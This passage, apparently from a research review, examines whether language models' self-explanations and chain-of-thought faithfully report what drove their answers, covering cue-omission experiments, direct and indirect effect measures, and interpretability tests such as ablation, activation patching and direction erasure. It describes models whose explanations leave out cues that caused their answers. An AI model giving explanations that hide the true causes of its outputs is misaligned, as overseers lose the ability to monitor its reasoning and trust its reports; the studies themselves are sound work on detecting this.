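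*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways such stand-ins can mislead. In its tests of explanations of text classifiers, half of the classifiers' answers were wrong. A language model given the category names but no explanations still predicted more than 70 per cent of the answers on several datasets. It could do so by classifying the text itself and making many of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed its predictions little.

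Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents that shortcut but allows another. The highest-scoring "explanation" then just revealed which category each label stood for and contained no information about how the classifier worked. Mayne and colleagues avoid the first problem by subtracting the accuracy achieved without explanations. They also show the model's original answer both with and without the explanation, so repeating that answer in an explanation doesn't raise the score.

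### What an omission shows

Critics of self-explanations argue that an explanation is incomplete if it omits a cue that changed the answer, and that a reader who relies on it will misjudge the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) accept that such explanations may be incomplete but object to calling them unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, and any readable account of it has to condense it and leave parts out. What the explanation includes may still be true and may have helped produce the answer.

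They tested this on cases in which the reasoning did not mention the cue. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of these cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60 per cent in one. Where the answer changed, the original answer had depended on the reasoning.

They also measured how much of the cue's influence passed through the written reasoning. Let p be the probability of the cued answer:

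direct effect = p(cue, original reasoning) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no cue, reasoning written with the cue) − p(no cue, original reasoning)

Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither the cue nor the altered reasoning, 0.30 with only the cue and 0.45 with only the altered reasoning. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so the reasoning transmits much of the cue's influence even if it never names the cue. In that case, a reader would see real steps towards the answer but not what prompted them. For a cue attributed to a professor, all three small models in the main experiment had a clear indirect effect.

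Another reply is that many cues state the answer, and a model needs little reasoning to copy it, so there may be little reasoning to report. The same experiment offers some support for this. Tags that stated the answer mostly affected the model's answer directly, while a subtler cue, black squares beside the right options in worked examples, mostly affected it through the reasoning. This limits how far the results of cue tests apply to harder problems, where a model may have to write out the steps that matter. Leaving out the cue is still a fault, because the cue caused the answer and the explanation could name it in a few words.

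Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions result from limited space. Forcing a model to write more could produce unnatural text, so they sampled up to 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the cue. With c mentions among n explanations, the chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor cue, it reached almost 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B with 16 explanations, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two small models. For the tags and black squares it barely rose.

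This is weak evidence about whether lack of space causes the omissions. The chance that at least one of k explanations mentions a cue has to rise with k whenever some explanations mention it, whatever the reason the others do not. If 10 of 100 explanations mention a cue, the chance that at least one of 16 drawn from them does so is 84 per cent, but someone who reads only one has a 10 per cent chance of learning about the cue. Zaman and Srivastava answer that random variation would not produce such different curves for different cues, but a cue that the model almost never mentions would give a flat curve anyway. The model used to identify mentions was also unreliable. It found only 31 per cent of them, and only 36 per cent of those it reported were real.

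Explanations do not seem to leave out influences mainly because they are too short. In the Anthropic study, reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. Young found no consistent relation between the typical length of a model's reasoning and how often it acknowledged the cue. No explanation can list every influence, but even a short one could have started with the cue, which was the only thing the experimenter had changed. The omissions are good evidence that the explanations are incomplete, but they do little to show that the stated reasons are false.

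### Using a cause without naming it

When an explanation omits a cause of the model's answer, the computation that produced the explanation might have built a plausible story from the answer alone, without using that cause. It might also have used the cause without naming it. The text could be identical in both cases, so reading more explanations can't show which one occurred. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) sets out what evidence from inside the model would be needed.

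The experiments used multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence in which a domain expert endorsed a wrong option. Adding this sentence raised the rate at which three models with two to eight billion weights chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The researcher then asked each model why it had chosen the option. The models named the expert in 0.4, 1.8 and 6.4 per cent of their explanations. The researcher cut off each explanation after 48 tokens, so some might have named the expert if they had continued.

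To find out whether the explanation depends on the cue internally, a researcher can keep the answer fixed, alter only the internal information about the cue, and check whether the probabilities of the explanation's words change. The alteration has to do more than a similar one that carries no information about the cue, because almost any disturbance has some effect. Eftekharizadeh ran three versions of this test, each with its own control:

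| Intervention | Result that suggests use of the cue | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate components while the model explains its answer | A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Random components of the same kind and layer |
| Patch activations from the answering run into the explaining run | The explanation's probabilities change | Activations from a run in which the expert endorsed another option |
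| Find a direction that shows which option the expert endorsed, then erase it | The probabilities move towards those for another endorsement | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled endorsements |

The ablation test, run on the smallest of the three models, was inconclusive. Ablating the selected components had 1.85 times the effect of ablating random ones, below the threshold of 2 that the researcher had set in advance.

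The control experiment weakened the patching result. Activations from a run with the original endorsement moved the probabilities by 0.194, and activations from a run with a different endorsement moved them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which endorsement that run contained.

In the third test, the directions recovered the endorsed option, explaining at least 94 per cent of the variation in each model. This shows that the information was present, as expected with the expert's sentence still in the prompt, but not that the explanation used it. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction had 0.28 per cent of the effect of actually changing the endorsement. Erasing random directions had less effect, but erasing directions fitted to scrambled endorsements had 61 to 76 per cent as much effect as erasing the original direction.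 Eftekharizadeh had required this control to have less than half as much.

None of the three models passed, but this means only that the intervention found no evidence that the explanation depends on the cue. The explanation might still depend on it through other components, or through a pattern that a single direction can't capture. The tests examined justifications written after the answer, so the results don't apply to reasoning written before it. Zaman and Srivastava found that a cue can influence the answer through such earlier reasoning.

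A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did pass one version of the test, in which the researcher replaced the information along the direction instead of erasing it. The effect was 0.05 per cent as large as the effect of actually changing the endorsement. But the replacement altered the model's activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, so its size might explain the result. The comparison also changed two things at once, because an expert who endorses a different option no longer agrees with the answer that the model is explaining. To distinguish use of the cue from these alternatives, a study would need to use interventions of equal size and vary the endorsed option independently of whether the expert agrees with the answer.
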